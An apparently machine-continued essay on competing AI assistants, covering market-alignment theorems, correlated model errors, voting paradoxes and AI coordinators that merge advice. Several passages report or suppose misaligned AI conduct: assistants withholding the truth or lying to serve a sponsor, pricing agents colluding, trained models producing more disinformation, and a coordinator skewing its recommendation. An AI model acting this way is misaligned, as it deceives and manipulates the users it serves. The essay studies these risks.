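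| | Doctor | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two brands:** nothing revealed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Two brands:** truth revealed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **With a generic worth 0.45:** nothing revealed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **With a generic worth 0.45:** truth revealed | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The outcome can be good even when the guarantee is weak. If the generic is worth 0.45 whichever brand is right, she never takes it, and the second assistant still gains by telling her the truth. The error of 0.075 comes entirely from the generic, which doesn't affect her decision. Collina and colleagues note, for one version of their model, that the inequality has to hold only for outcomes that can arise.

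### Why she loses at most 2ε

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let V be what the user would get from a single, perfectly aligned assistant. Take any equilibrium and suppose one provider switches to the conversation rule that assistant would use. The user could then ignore the other providers and get at least V. Because the providers started in equilibrium, no provider can gain by making this switch.

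The proof needs one more condition, which is that it does not matter which assistant tells the truth. Whichever provider makes the switch, the user must end up acting in the same way. There is then a single "truthful outcome", and each provider likes it no better than the equilibrium. The weighted average of their payoffs must therefore be no higher in the truthful outcome either. Since that average is always within ε of the user's own payoff (the constant c cancels),

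V − ε ≤ average if the truth comes out ≤ average in equilibrium ≤ her equilibrium payoff + ε

and she gets at least V − 2ε.

The extra condition holds whenever an aligned assistant could tell the user exactly which action is best for her, because she will take that action no matter which assistant recommends it. It can fail when the conversation is too short, or the matter too complicated, for an aligned assistant to convey everything she needs. Her choice will then depend on what the other assistants add.

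The result covers every equilibrium, including the one that is worst for the user. At least one equilibrium exists if full disclosure is possible, because when two assistants tell her everything, neither can change her decision by withholding information.

### A less rational user

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who does not always choose the best option. In each round of conversation, she honestly reports how good each action looks to her. At the end she chooses at random, favoring the actions that look better. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(λ × its estimated value), a rule economists call quantal response. A larger λ means fewer mistakes. With λ at 10, a doctor who knows that one drug is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4 chooses the better one 88% of the time.

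This randomness makes the proof easier. A doctor who always takes the drug that looks best may change her mind over a tiny difference, so two assistants that taught her almost the same thing could lead her to opposite choices. With quantal response, she would behave almost the same way after hearing either. An aligned assistant then only has to teach her roughly what each action is worth. Her loss is at most 2ε plus one term for errors in her estimates and another for her random mistakes. A larger λ shrinks the second term but increases the first.

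The theorem also assumes that her information overlaps with the assistants', so that hers is worth less once she has theirs. Even then, the guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest. By the paper's formulas, a doctor who wants to know the value of two drugs to within 0.01, with 95% probability, needs about 10²⁰ rounds of conversation. Real conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

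### A user who picks one assistant

In the third version, the user tries all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best on average, much as a hospital might sign a contract with a single provider after a trial. She again loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned assistant, and this time the proof needs no further condition. Any provider that switched to the aligned rule would win her business, and she would get the same advice whichever provider switched.

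She consults only one assistant here, but she still benefits from having a choice. If both drug companies offered uninformative assistants, she might settle on the first and always take drug 1. The second company could then offer a truthful assistant, win her over and raise its payoff from 0.2 to 0.6. Of the three results, this is the easiest to apply to ordinary life, because she needs to know only how well each assistant has served her.

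### How closely mixtures of models match people

The theorems matter little unless some mixture of real assistants comes close to a real person's goals. Collina and colleagues tested this on 1,000 short moral scenarios from ETHICS, film ratings from MovieLens, and answers to Pew surveys from OpinionQA. For each dataset, they fitted a weighted mixture of models to part of the data and measured its error on the rest.

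| Dataset | The "user" | The "assistants" | Mean squared error of the best mixture, against the best single assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to judge like an ordinary person | 100 rewordings of that prompt | 52% lower |
| MovieLens | Average human rating of each film | 100 rewordings of an "average viewer" prompt | 75% lower (71% if the weights must add up to 1) |
| OpinionQA | Individual survey respondents, 50 from each of four panels | Nine language models | Lower in all four panels |

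The ETHICS test is the least convincing, since both the user and the assistants are the same model with slightly different instructions, whereas MovieLens and OpinionQA use real people's answers. The results were similar when the assistants had distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of different film genres.

These figures measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error for any action in any state. A mixture can fit most films well and still be badly wrong about a few. Squaring the errors also makes the gains look bigger, since a 75% cut in mean squared error halves the typical error and a 52% cut reduces it by about 31%.

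The choice of weights mattered a great deal. On MovieLens, a simple average of all the assistants was worse than the best single one. The best mixtures gave weight to only about 18 of the 100 assistants on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. In the theorems, competition produces the benefit without anyone having to find the weights. A user who just averages the answers she gets can't count on the same benefit.

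### Simulated markets

Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one assistant. They used three small payoff tables, two invented and one based on MovieLens, with up to five or six assistants. Each assistant starts with the advice policy that would suit it best if it were alone, and the user picks the policy that serves her best. The other assistants then take turns offering policies that are better for both her and themselves, until none of them can.

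The user never did worse than the theorem's 2ε bound allows. She usually did better, but in a few cases her result exactly matched the bound, so it cannot be tightened in general. In most cases, much of the gain came from adding a second assistant. Collina and colleagues say in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that competition did not always help the user when market alignment failed.

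Competition among the assistants can help even then. One of the invented tables has three situations, each with its own best action, worth 0.92 to the user. That action is worth 0.95 to one assistant and 0.10 to the other four. A compromise action is worth 0.78 to the user and 0.70 to each assistant in every situation. Every assistant would therefore rather she always took the compromise than always knew which situation she was in.

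But suppose the situations are equally likely and all five assistants recommend the compromise. The first can raise its average payoff from 0.70 to 0.78 by telling the user when its favourite situation has occurred. This leaves the second with 0.50, which it can raise to 0.58 by revealing its situation too. The third then has 0.30, which it can raise to 0.38 by revealing the last one. The user therefore always learns which situation has occurred, although no weighted average of the assistants' payoffs favours telling her.

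No language models competed in these simulations. The assistants were rows of numbers, and a program found their best moves.

### When every provider leans the same way

If every provider profits when users buy more or keep chatting for longer, every weighted average will have that bias too. The generic drug example shows how this can hurt the user. Suppose both brands are worth 0.5 to the doctor, and the generic is worth either 0.6 or 0.3, with equal probability. If she learns nothing, she avoids the generic and divides her prescriptions equally between the brands, and each assistant gets 0.65. If either assistant revealed the truth, she would prescribe the generic half the time, and each would get 0.625. So neither reveals it, and she gets 0.5 instead of the 0.55 she would average if she knew the truth.

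One newcomer with the opposite bias is enough to fix this. Suppose a health insurer launches an assistant that gains 0.3 whenever she prescribes the generic. The three biases now cancel exactly. The insurer's assistant gets 0.5 if she stays ignorant and 0.7 if she learns the truth, so it tells her. This only works if someone has a reason to enter the market with the missing bias. Models from different companies may also share biases that nobody chose, because their training is similar.

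Competition might even create a shared bias. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer to the alternatives. They checked for five kinds of harm, including false product claims and disinformation. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After one form of training, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Many of the other increases were small in absolute terms. For example, false claims in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

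These models competed for approval, whereas the theorems assume that the user can tell which assistant serves her best. The difference matters most when a user chooses an assistant after a trial period. If she chooses based on which answers she liked, providers have a reason to make their answers likeable. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

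### Collusion

In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone, but providers might also act together. In the example with two brands, they have no reason to, because their payoffs total 1.2 if the truth comes out and only 1.0 if both stay silent. The first company would gain less from silence than it would have to pay the second to keep quiet. The same holds whenever market alignment is exact and the weights are equal, because the providers' combined payoff then rises and falls with the user's. If the weights are unequal, providers may profit from a secret deal.

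The example with the generic is less reassuring, since the two drug companies both gain from silence and don't need an agreement to maintain it. But once the insurer enters, they would struggle to keep the truth quiet, because the insurer gains 0.2 if it comes out and the two companies together lose only 0.05.

All of this concerns a game that the providers play once. Real providers meet repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that stops cooperating with them. The closest evidence on language models comes from experiments on pricing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes one in which Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that such agents settle on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to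 collude. They seem to do this partly because they predict that a price cut will provoke retaliation. Small changes to the prompt can substantially affect how high the prices go.

The evidence is mixed on whether differences between agents, which market alignment requires, reduce collusion. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices high, and differences between agents generally weakened this collusion. But pairing a large model with a small one could strengthen it, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which studies markets of different language models, suggests that variety does not reliably disrupt collusion.

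Collusion could be harder to sustain over advice than over prices, because sellers see a rival's price cut at once, while what an assistant tells a user is private. However, a provider could open an account with a competitor and ask its assistant questions, and could probably find out in an afternoon whether it had started to recommend generics.

### Knowing how an assistant behaves

The user in the model knows every assistant's conversation rule before she asks anything. Collina and colleagues suggest that real users know this indirectly, from the product they are using and how it has answered them and others before. That is plausible for everyday questions, but much less so for a decision like Ruth's move to Bristol, a kind she may face only a few times in her life.

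The argument requires the doctor to know how each assistant behaves. Suppose she cannot tell an assistant that reports the truth from one that always names its sponsor's drug. If she believes whatever the second assistant says, it gets 0.8 by always naming drug 2 and only 0.6 by telling the truth. Once she realises this, she stops listening, and a provider that offers the truth gains nothing from doing so. The situation is then close to cheap talk. Published audits of how assistants behave could restore some of this knowledge.

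Providers can also change their assistants after the user has formed a view of them. The theoretical model assumes that providers commit to keeping a deployed assistant fixed, which made sense for language models that took months to train and remembered little between conversations. Collina and colleagues accept that theoretical models without this commitment may become more relevant as assistants adapt over time.

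The providers also need great skill. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Hossain and colleagues that even finding one adviser's best response to the others is NP-hard in a similar game, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Companies that adjust their products by trial and error may not reach an equilibrium. In the simulations, the assistants reached one by taking turns to improve, which is mildly encouraging, but those markets were tiny.

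### Other users and unshared information

The original model has only one user, but real providers serve millions, and what one user learns may depend on what the provider wants the others to do. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to many users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and find that a version of the guarantee still holds if each provider can treat every user differently.

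If a provider has to give everyone the same answers, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose two users face the same choice, and two providers know the right answer. Provider 1 gains a little if Ann chooses correctly, but gains more if Ben doesn't know what to choose and does nothing. Provider 2 has the same preferences with Ann and Ben swapped. Neither provider will reveal the answer, because telling one user means telling both. If the providers can personalise their answers, provider 1 tells Ann and provider 2 tells Ben.

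The follow-up also drops the assumption that all the assistants have the same information, and the guarantee then covers only the information that the relevant assistants share. This is a serious limit for someone like Ruth. Her savings assistant has her balance, the jobs site has data on how quickly staff leave the hospital, and the travel assistant has the train fares. She may well learn all of this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

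Collina and colleagues tested the new conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. Mixtures of models matched most groups' opinions well, and larger mixtures did better, but some groups remained harder to match. The guarantee for providers that cannot personalise needs a stricter condition, roughly that each provider's goals are a mixture of its users' goals. The errors for that condition were about 40% larger.

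### Assistants designed as if they had no rivals

A single misaligned adviser may help the user very little. Yachbes and Tardos consider a user who has to guess the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and an adviser that wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. The adviser commits to a policy in advance, as the jobs site did with its screening test. If the questions are unrelated, she gets no more right with the adviser's help than without it. If they are related, misleading her about one may require informing her about another, so she can gain something. But the adviser can never remove more than half of her expected errors. For example, if she would expect to get seven out of ten right by herself, she can't expect more than 8.5 with its help.

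Adding a second adviser with the opposite bias does not necessarily solve this. In an appendix, Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but each gains more when the verdict is correct. Their payoffs add up to the judge's, so the biases cancel exactly.

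Suppose each lawyer prepares a case as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the initial odds anyway. The defence chooses a test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Those it clears are equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits them. She averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening to either side. Full information would have given her 2.

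If the prosecutor took the defence's test into account, it would expose the guilty defendants who had passed it and double its own payoff from 2/3 to 4/3. The judge benefits only when at least one lawyer responds to the other. Similarly, if each provider designed its chatbot as though it were the customer's only source of advice, someone who asks two chatbots about a mortgage may learn nothing useful from comparing them, even if their biases cancel perfectly.

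## Combining conflicting advice into one recommendation

Someone who has asked several assistants still has to make one decision. She can compare the answers herself or have them combined, for example by majority vote or by another AI system. Combining answers can remove a mistake that only one assistant makes, but not one that most of them share, and models from different companies share many mistakes.

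### What a vote adds

Suppose Ruth wants to know whether the hospital in Bristol will still fund the post in three years. Each of her assistants gets questions like this right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If she asks three and goes with the majority, she is right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time. With five assistants the figure is 83.7%, and with nine it is 90.1%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this reasoning in 1785. It also shows that when assistants are usually wrong, their majority is less accurate than a single assistant. If each of three is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

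Many people have only two assistants, so a majority vote can't settle a disagreement. If each is independently right 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, and 84% of those shared answers are right. On the other 42%, one of them is right but Ruth can't tell which, so she has to guess and her overall accuracy is still 70%. But she now knows which questions to check, and if she could settle all the disputed ones correctly herself, she would be right 91% of the time.

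Voting can also make advice worse when assistants differ in accuracy. If one is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. Ruth would do better to listen only to the most accurate assistant, if she knew which one it was.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but argue that the stronger claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. They also see a tension between the two things a vote needs, competent voters and independent voters. For instance, voters who rely on the same good evidence are right more often, but they are all wrong when that evidence is misleading.

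### When assistants share mistakes

Now suppose Ruth asks five assistants to estimate the rent on a flat, and each is typically off by £200. Let σ² be the variance of each assistant's error, and let ρ be the correlation between any two assistants' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of k estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k

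If the errors are unrelated, averaging five estimates cuts Ruth's typical error from £200 to £89. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.6, averaging cuts it only to £165, and the five assistants are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about one and a half, independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for votes and points out that the variance never falls below a floor. With ρ at 0.6, Ruth's typical error would stay above £155 however many assistants she asked.

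The formula applies to errors that are as likely to be high as low. If all five assistants overestimate by £100, perhaps because they rely on the same letting agents' advertisements, the average will also be £100 too high.

Yes-or-no questions make it easier to see why agreement can be weak evidence. Suppose that on 60% of questions all five assistants repeat the same source, which is right 70% of the time, and that they judge the rest independently. The correlation between their answers is again 0.6.

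| | Five independent assistants | Five that often share a source |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 83.7% | 75.5% |
| All five agree | 17% | 67% |
| Right when all five agree | 98.6% | 72.9% |

Five independent assistants rarely all agree, but when they do, Ruth can be almost certain their answer is right. The five that share a source all agree on two questions out of three, and their unanimous answer is barely more reliable than one assistant's. A second assistant's agreement is useful evidence only if that assistant would probably have answered differently had the first been wrong.

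### How alike current models are

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Researchers therefore look at what models do when they are wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would match more often than chance,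 but the shared mistakes are still just as much of a problem for a user who relies on a vote.

Using assistants from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, sharing a developer raised a pair of models' rate of matching errors by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace. Accurate models made more similar errors even when their developers and designs differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that excludes the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each with models in its band from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This looks like the tension that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe.

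Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how this affects a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On three tasks, Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The last column below is an estimate of how accurate the panel would have been if its members had made errors at the same rates but independently.

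| Task (1,000 questions each) | Panel's majority | Best single model | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Claude and Gemini, which come from rival companies, were the most similar pair.

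The comparison slightly favors the best single model, because Kohli could identify that model only by looking at the right answers. People also disagree about many of the questions. But the pattern appears on a more practical subject too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. On about 14% of questions, then, someone who consulted all 15 would have seen the right answer but lost it by counting votes.

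Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. On Kohli's first set, all nine models agreed on about a third of the questions and were right on 90.9% of those. When at least one dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If the nine models were independent, about one unanimous answer in 5,000 would be wrong, but in fact about one in 11 was. A single dissent is therefore a good reason to check an answer, though unanimity doesn't justify skipping the check.

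These tests all have agreed answers, but Ruth will often ask more open questions, such as what to consider before she moves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same request were 71% to 82% similar on average, whereas randomly paired answers scored 10% to 20%.

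That comparison exaggerates the effect, because two answers to one request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of answers with different ideas scored above 80%. Jiang and colleagues' answers passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so Ruth may learn more by asking one assistant for less obvious considerations than by asking a third assistant the usual question.

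None of these models had an incentive to give a wrong answer. If several assistants also shared a commercial goal, their advice could be more alike than their scores on such tests suggest.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Even independent and honest assistants can together produce a recommendation that makes no sense. Suppose Ruth should accept the job if she can afford the move and the job is secure, and otherwise turn it down. She asks her usual chatbot, her savings assistant and a second chatbot.

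| | You can afford the move | The job is secure | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Savings assistant | No | Yes | No |
| Second chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each assistant's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. A coordinator that counted the votes in each column separately would tell Ruth that she can afford the move, that the job is secure, and that she should turn it down. If each assistant were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two premises, three assistants would produce this contradiction about 9% of the time.

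Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002) call its general form the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Two of the three workers accept each condition, but each worker doubts a different one, so all three vote against the device. A coordinator that followed the majority of Ruth's assistants on each condition could likewise advise her to make a move that all of them oppose.

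List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only rule with this difficulty. No rule can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it must work for any combination of consistent views, give every adviser equal weight, and decide each question by the same standard from the votes on that question alone.

The table shows why for three assistants. Under these conditions, only the number of votes for each statement matters. "You can afford the move", "the job is secure" and "do not accept" have two votes each, so the rule must endorse all three or none. Endorsing all three is contradictory, and endorsing none means recommending that Ruth accept a job that requires a move she can't afford.

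Combining rankings causes similar trouble. Suppose Ruth has three plans: move to Bristol, stay in Leeds, or try Bristol for six months while keeping her flat in Leeds. Her usual chatbot ranks the move first, then the trial, then staying. A second, more cautious chatbot ranks the trial first, then staying, then the move. Her savings assistant ranks staying first, then the move, and puts the trial last because she would pay two rents.

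| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chatbot | Move | Trial | Stay |
| Second chatbot | Trial | Stay | Move |
| Savings assistant | Stay | Move | Trial |

Two of the three assistants prefer the move to the trial, two prefer the trial to staying, and two prefer staying to the move. Whichever plan Ruth chooses, two assistants would prefer the same alternative. If all rankings were equally likely, three assistants would produce such a cycle about 6% of the time.

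A coordinator that compares the plans two at a time will still pick a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the comparisons. If it compares the move with the trial first, the move wins that round and then loses to staying. If it compares the trial with staying first, the final choice is for Ruth to move to Bristol. If it compares staying with the move first, the final choice is the trial.

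### Ways out and their costs

List and Pettit describe a basic choice between following the majority on every question, which risks contradiction, and keeping the answers consistent, which can mean overruling the majority on some question. A coordinator could take votes only on the premises and work out the conclusion from them, or take a vote only on the conclusion. It could also keep the majority's conclusion and reject one of the premises. In Ruth's case, the coordinator would recommend moving to Bristol if it took votes on the premises, and staying in Leeds if it took a vote on the conclusion.

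These procedures make different kinds of mistake. The table gives the chance of the right decision if three independent assistants each judge each premise correctly 70% of the time.

| | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true, so she should accept | 61% | 49% |
| One is true, so she should refuse | 83% | 89% |
| Neither is true, so she should refuse | 95% | 98% |

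If the four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely, both procedures are right about 81% of the time. Voting on the premises is better at recognising a good job, and voting on the conclusion is better at avoiding a bad one. Another advantage of voting on the premises is that Ruth can check some of them herself.

However, voting on premises gives a biased assistant a reason to lie about them. The savings assistant believes the job is secure. If its goal is to keep Ruth in Leeds, it can vote that the job is insecure, and the premise that the job is secure then loses two votes to one. The result also depends on who chose the premises. A jobs site that set up the question might leave out job security.

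Giving the assistants modestly different weights doesn't prevent contradictions. With weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, any two assistants still outvote the third, so the results are the same as with equal weights. If one assistant has more than half the weight, the advice will be consistent, but the other assistants will never affect it. It is more promising to let the savings assistant settle whether Ruth can afford the move, let another assistant settle whether the job is secure, and then draw the conclusion from their answers. Ruth then has to know which assistant is competent and loyal on each question. The jobs site may have the most information about how secure the job is, but it earns a fee if she signs.

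Weighting the models does little to correct shared errors either. Kohli weighted each of the nine models by its accuracy, which raised the panel's score on the first set from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across all four tasks, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters. A method that tried to correct for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another.

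For numerical advice, the choice of rule matters most when an assistant has a goal of its own. Suppose the right rent is £1,600. An honest chatbot recommends that figure, while the savings and letting assistants recommend £1,500 and £1,700, which suit their goals. The average is £1,600. But if the letting assistant can predict that Ruth will take the average, it can recommend £2,000 and raise the result to £1,700. The savings assistant has the same incentive to understate. If Ruth takes the middle figure instead, neither gains anything by exaggerating, because £1,600 stays in the middle. This protects her only while assistants biased in the same direction are in the minority. With two letting assistants and one honest chatbot, the middle figure will be a letting assistant's.

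Advisers can disagree without their majority votes contradicting each other. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that majority voting is consistent when, roughly, the advisers can be lined up, for example from most to least cautious, so that on every question those who say yes stand at one end and those who say no at the other. Ruth's assistants may not line up this way, since one prioritizes money and another the job.

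She can also use the assistants only for facts and arguments, and rank the plans herself. Her ranking won't be circular if her preferences are consistent, and no coordinator can influence it by choosing the order in which plans are compared. This is more work for her, and she loses whatever accuracy a vote would have added, though that may not be much with assistants as similar as today's.

### AI systems as coordinators

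Some systems now put a question to several models and have another model write a single answer. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such system on 100 long research questions in fields such as finance, medicine, law and shopping. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered separately, without internet access. Grok 4.6 compared their answers in a set of notes, then wrote a final answer from the notes alone. DeepSeek Flash graded the results against a checklist for each question.

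The combined answers scored 71.0 on average, against 70.5 for Claude, 64.8 for GPT and 62.7 for Gemini. The half-point lead over Claude is well within the margin of error, and each scored higher than the other on 49 questions. The system produced nearly three times as much text per question as Claude alone, counting the separate answers and the notes. Someone who already knew that Claude was the strongest of the three would have gained little from the other two, but the system would have given anyone else an answer about as good as Claude's without their having to find out which model was strongest.

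The combined answers lost many of the points on which the models differed. The table shows how often a point the checklist rewarded reached the final answer, grouped by how many of the three models had covered it. In the simpler method, Grok merged the three answers in one step without writing notes.

| Models that covered the point | With notes | In one step |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.1% | 97.4% |
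| Two | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 2.4% |

About half of the good points that came from only one model disappeared, and people consult several assistants to find such points. It is unclear whether the notes help, because the simpler method scored higher on the 68 questions where both methods reported the same version of Grok.

A useful answer can be lost when several are combined, as happened with a question about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. Gemini and Claude both earned full marks on whether a budget of €15,000 would be enough. Grok stressed the uncertainties in its notes, and the final answer was so heavily hedged that it earned one mark out of four. A user could trace this in the notes, but they averaged 7,150 words, longer than the answers themselves.

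Summaries of human opinion have a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a study of 1,000 Americans, who gave their opinions and said whether they thought they were in the minority. On both questions examined, every model's summary represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else.

The coordinator's instructions may contribute to this. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) reproduces a prompt for merging several models' responses. The prompt includes a warning that some responses may be biased or incorrect and a request for a single refined reply, but no instruction to report where the responses disagreed. In *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for machine-learning research, three models work separately and then criticise one another's drafts. The model that combines the drafts must address their disagreements and give reasons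 for each choice. If a consumer product used a similar instruction, Ruth would at least learn that her assistants had disagreed about the rent.

If the models argue until they agree, there is a risk that the one least likely to change its answer will decide the outcome. *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested such debates with models that are now long outdated. Two models of similar ability did somewhat better together than either did alone. But when GPT-4 debated the weaker ChatGPT on a test of everyday physical knowledge, their joint accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 95.2% for GPT-4 alone. With a third model in the debate, joint accuracy fell to 86.0%.

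A coordinator may also side with the assistant it most resembles. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every marker gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for their accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues found that markers were especially generous to weaker models from their own company. A model can't easily recognise a mistake it would have made itself. These models were marking exam answers, but a coordinator makes similar judgements when two assistants disagree.

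A coordinator with its own goal is a more serious problem. Suppose the letting agent offers Ruth a free app that works out the right rent from all her assistants' answers but, like the agent's own assistant, is designed to get her to spend £100 more. If she sees only the app's figure, she is again relying on a single biased adviser, and her typical error is £176, compared with about £26 when she heard the letting and savings assistants in turn.

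Such a coordinator might be able to skew the recommendation without including anything false. It could put the three plans in an order that led to the one favoured by its bias, choose the premises for a vote, or leave out an awkward point that only one assistant had made. Since systems with no intended bias already leave out about half of such points, Ruth would find it hard to tell bias from ordinary summarising.

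A user who relies on one assistant, the coordinator, to combine the others' advice is better protected if she can read their original answers. She need not read them all, because a coordinator that expects occasional checks has more reason to report the answers accurately. Combining them by a fixed rule she chose, such as taking the middle figure, leaves even less room for the coordinator's own goals to affect the recommendation. She could also ask a second coordinator from another provider, but if the two disagreed, she would have to decide which to believe.

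## How people decide when AI advisers agree or disagree

If Ruth reads her assistants' answers herself instead of leaving them to a coordinator, she has to decide how much to trust their agreement. Experiments on questions with a right answer suggest that people rely heavily on a unanimous panel of AI advisers, even when it is wrong. Seeing the advisers disagree makes people more independent, but it also makes them reject more good advice. Extra advisers have improved accuracy only slightly, and not on every task.

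### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 of their 348 participants advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant made 50 predictions on a single task and had the same number of advisers throughout. The three tasks were to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

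On the income task, participants with three advisers got 73.7% of final predictions right, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, the median participant got 68% right with three advisers and 64% with one. These gains amount to one and a half or two extra correct predictions out of 50. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Participants with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task, though the dating result was close to significant (p = 0.064).

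Tsuchiya and Baba infer that there is an optimal panel size, but their evidence is thin. Each group had only 26 to 32 people, and the reported accuracy results compare each panel with a single adviser, so five advisers may well be no worse than three.

Participants probably benefited less from having several advisers than they could have. As with Ruth's assistants, a majority of three independent advisers of this accuracy would be right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of five would be right more often. These advisers all learned from the same 500 cases, so their majority votes were probably less accurate than that. But on the dating task, the median participant with three advisers did slightly worse than they would have done by copying a single adviser every time. Studies of human advisers have similarly found that people like to choose between opinions and rarely do better than a simple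 average of them.

### Unanimous and split panels

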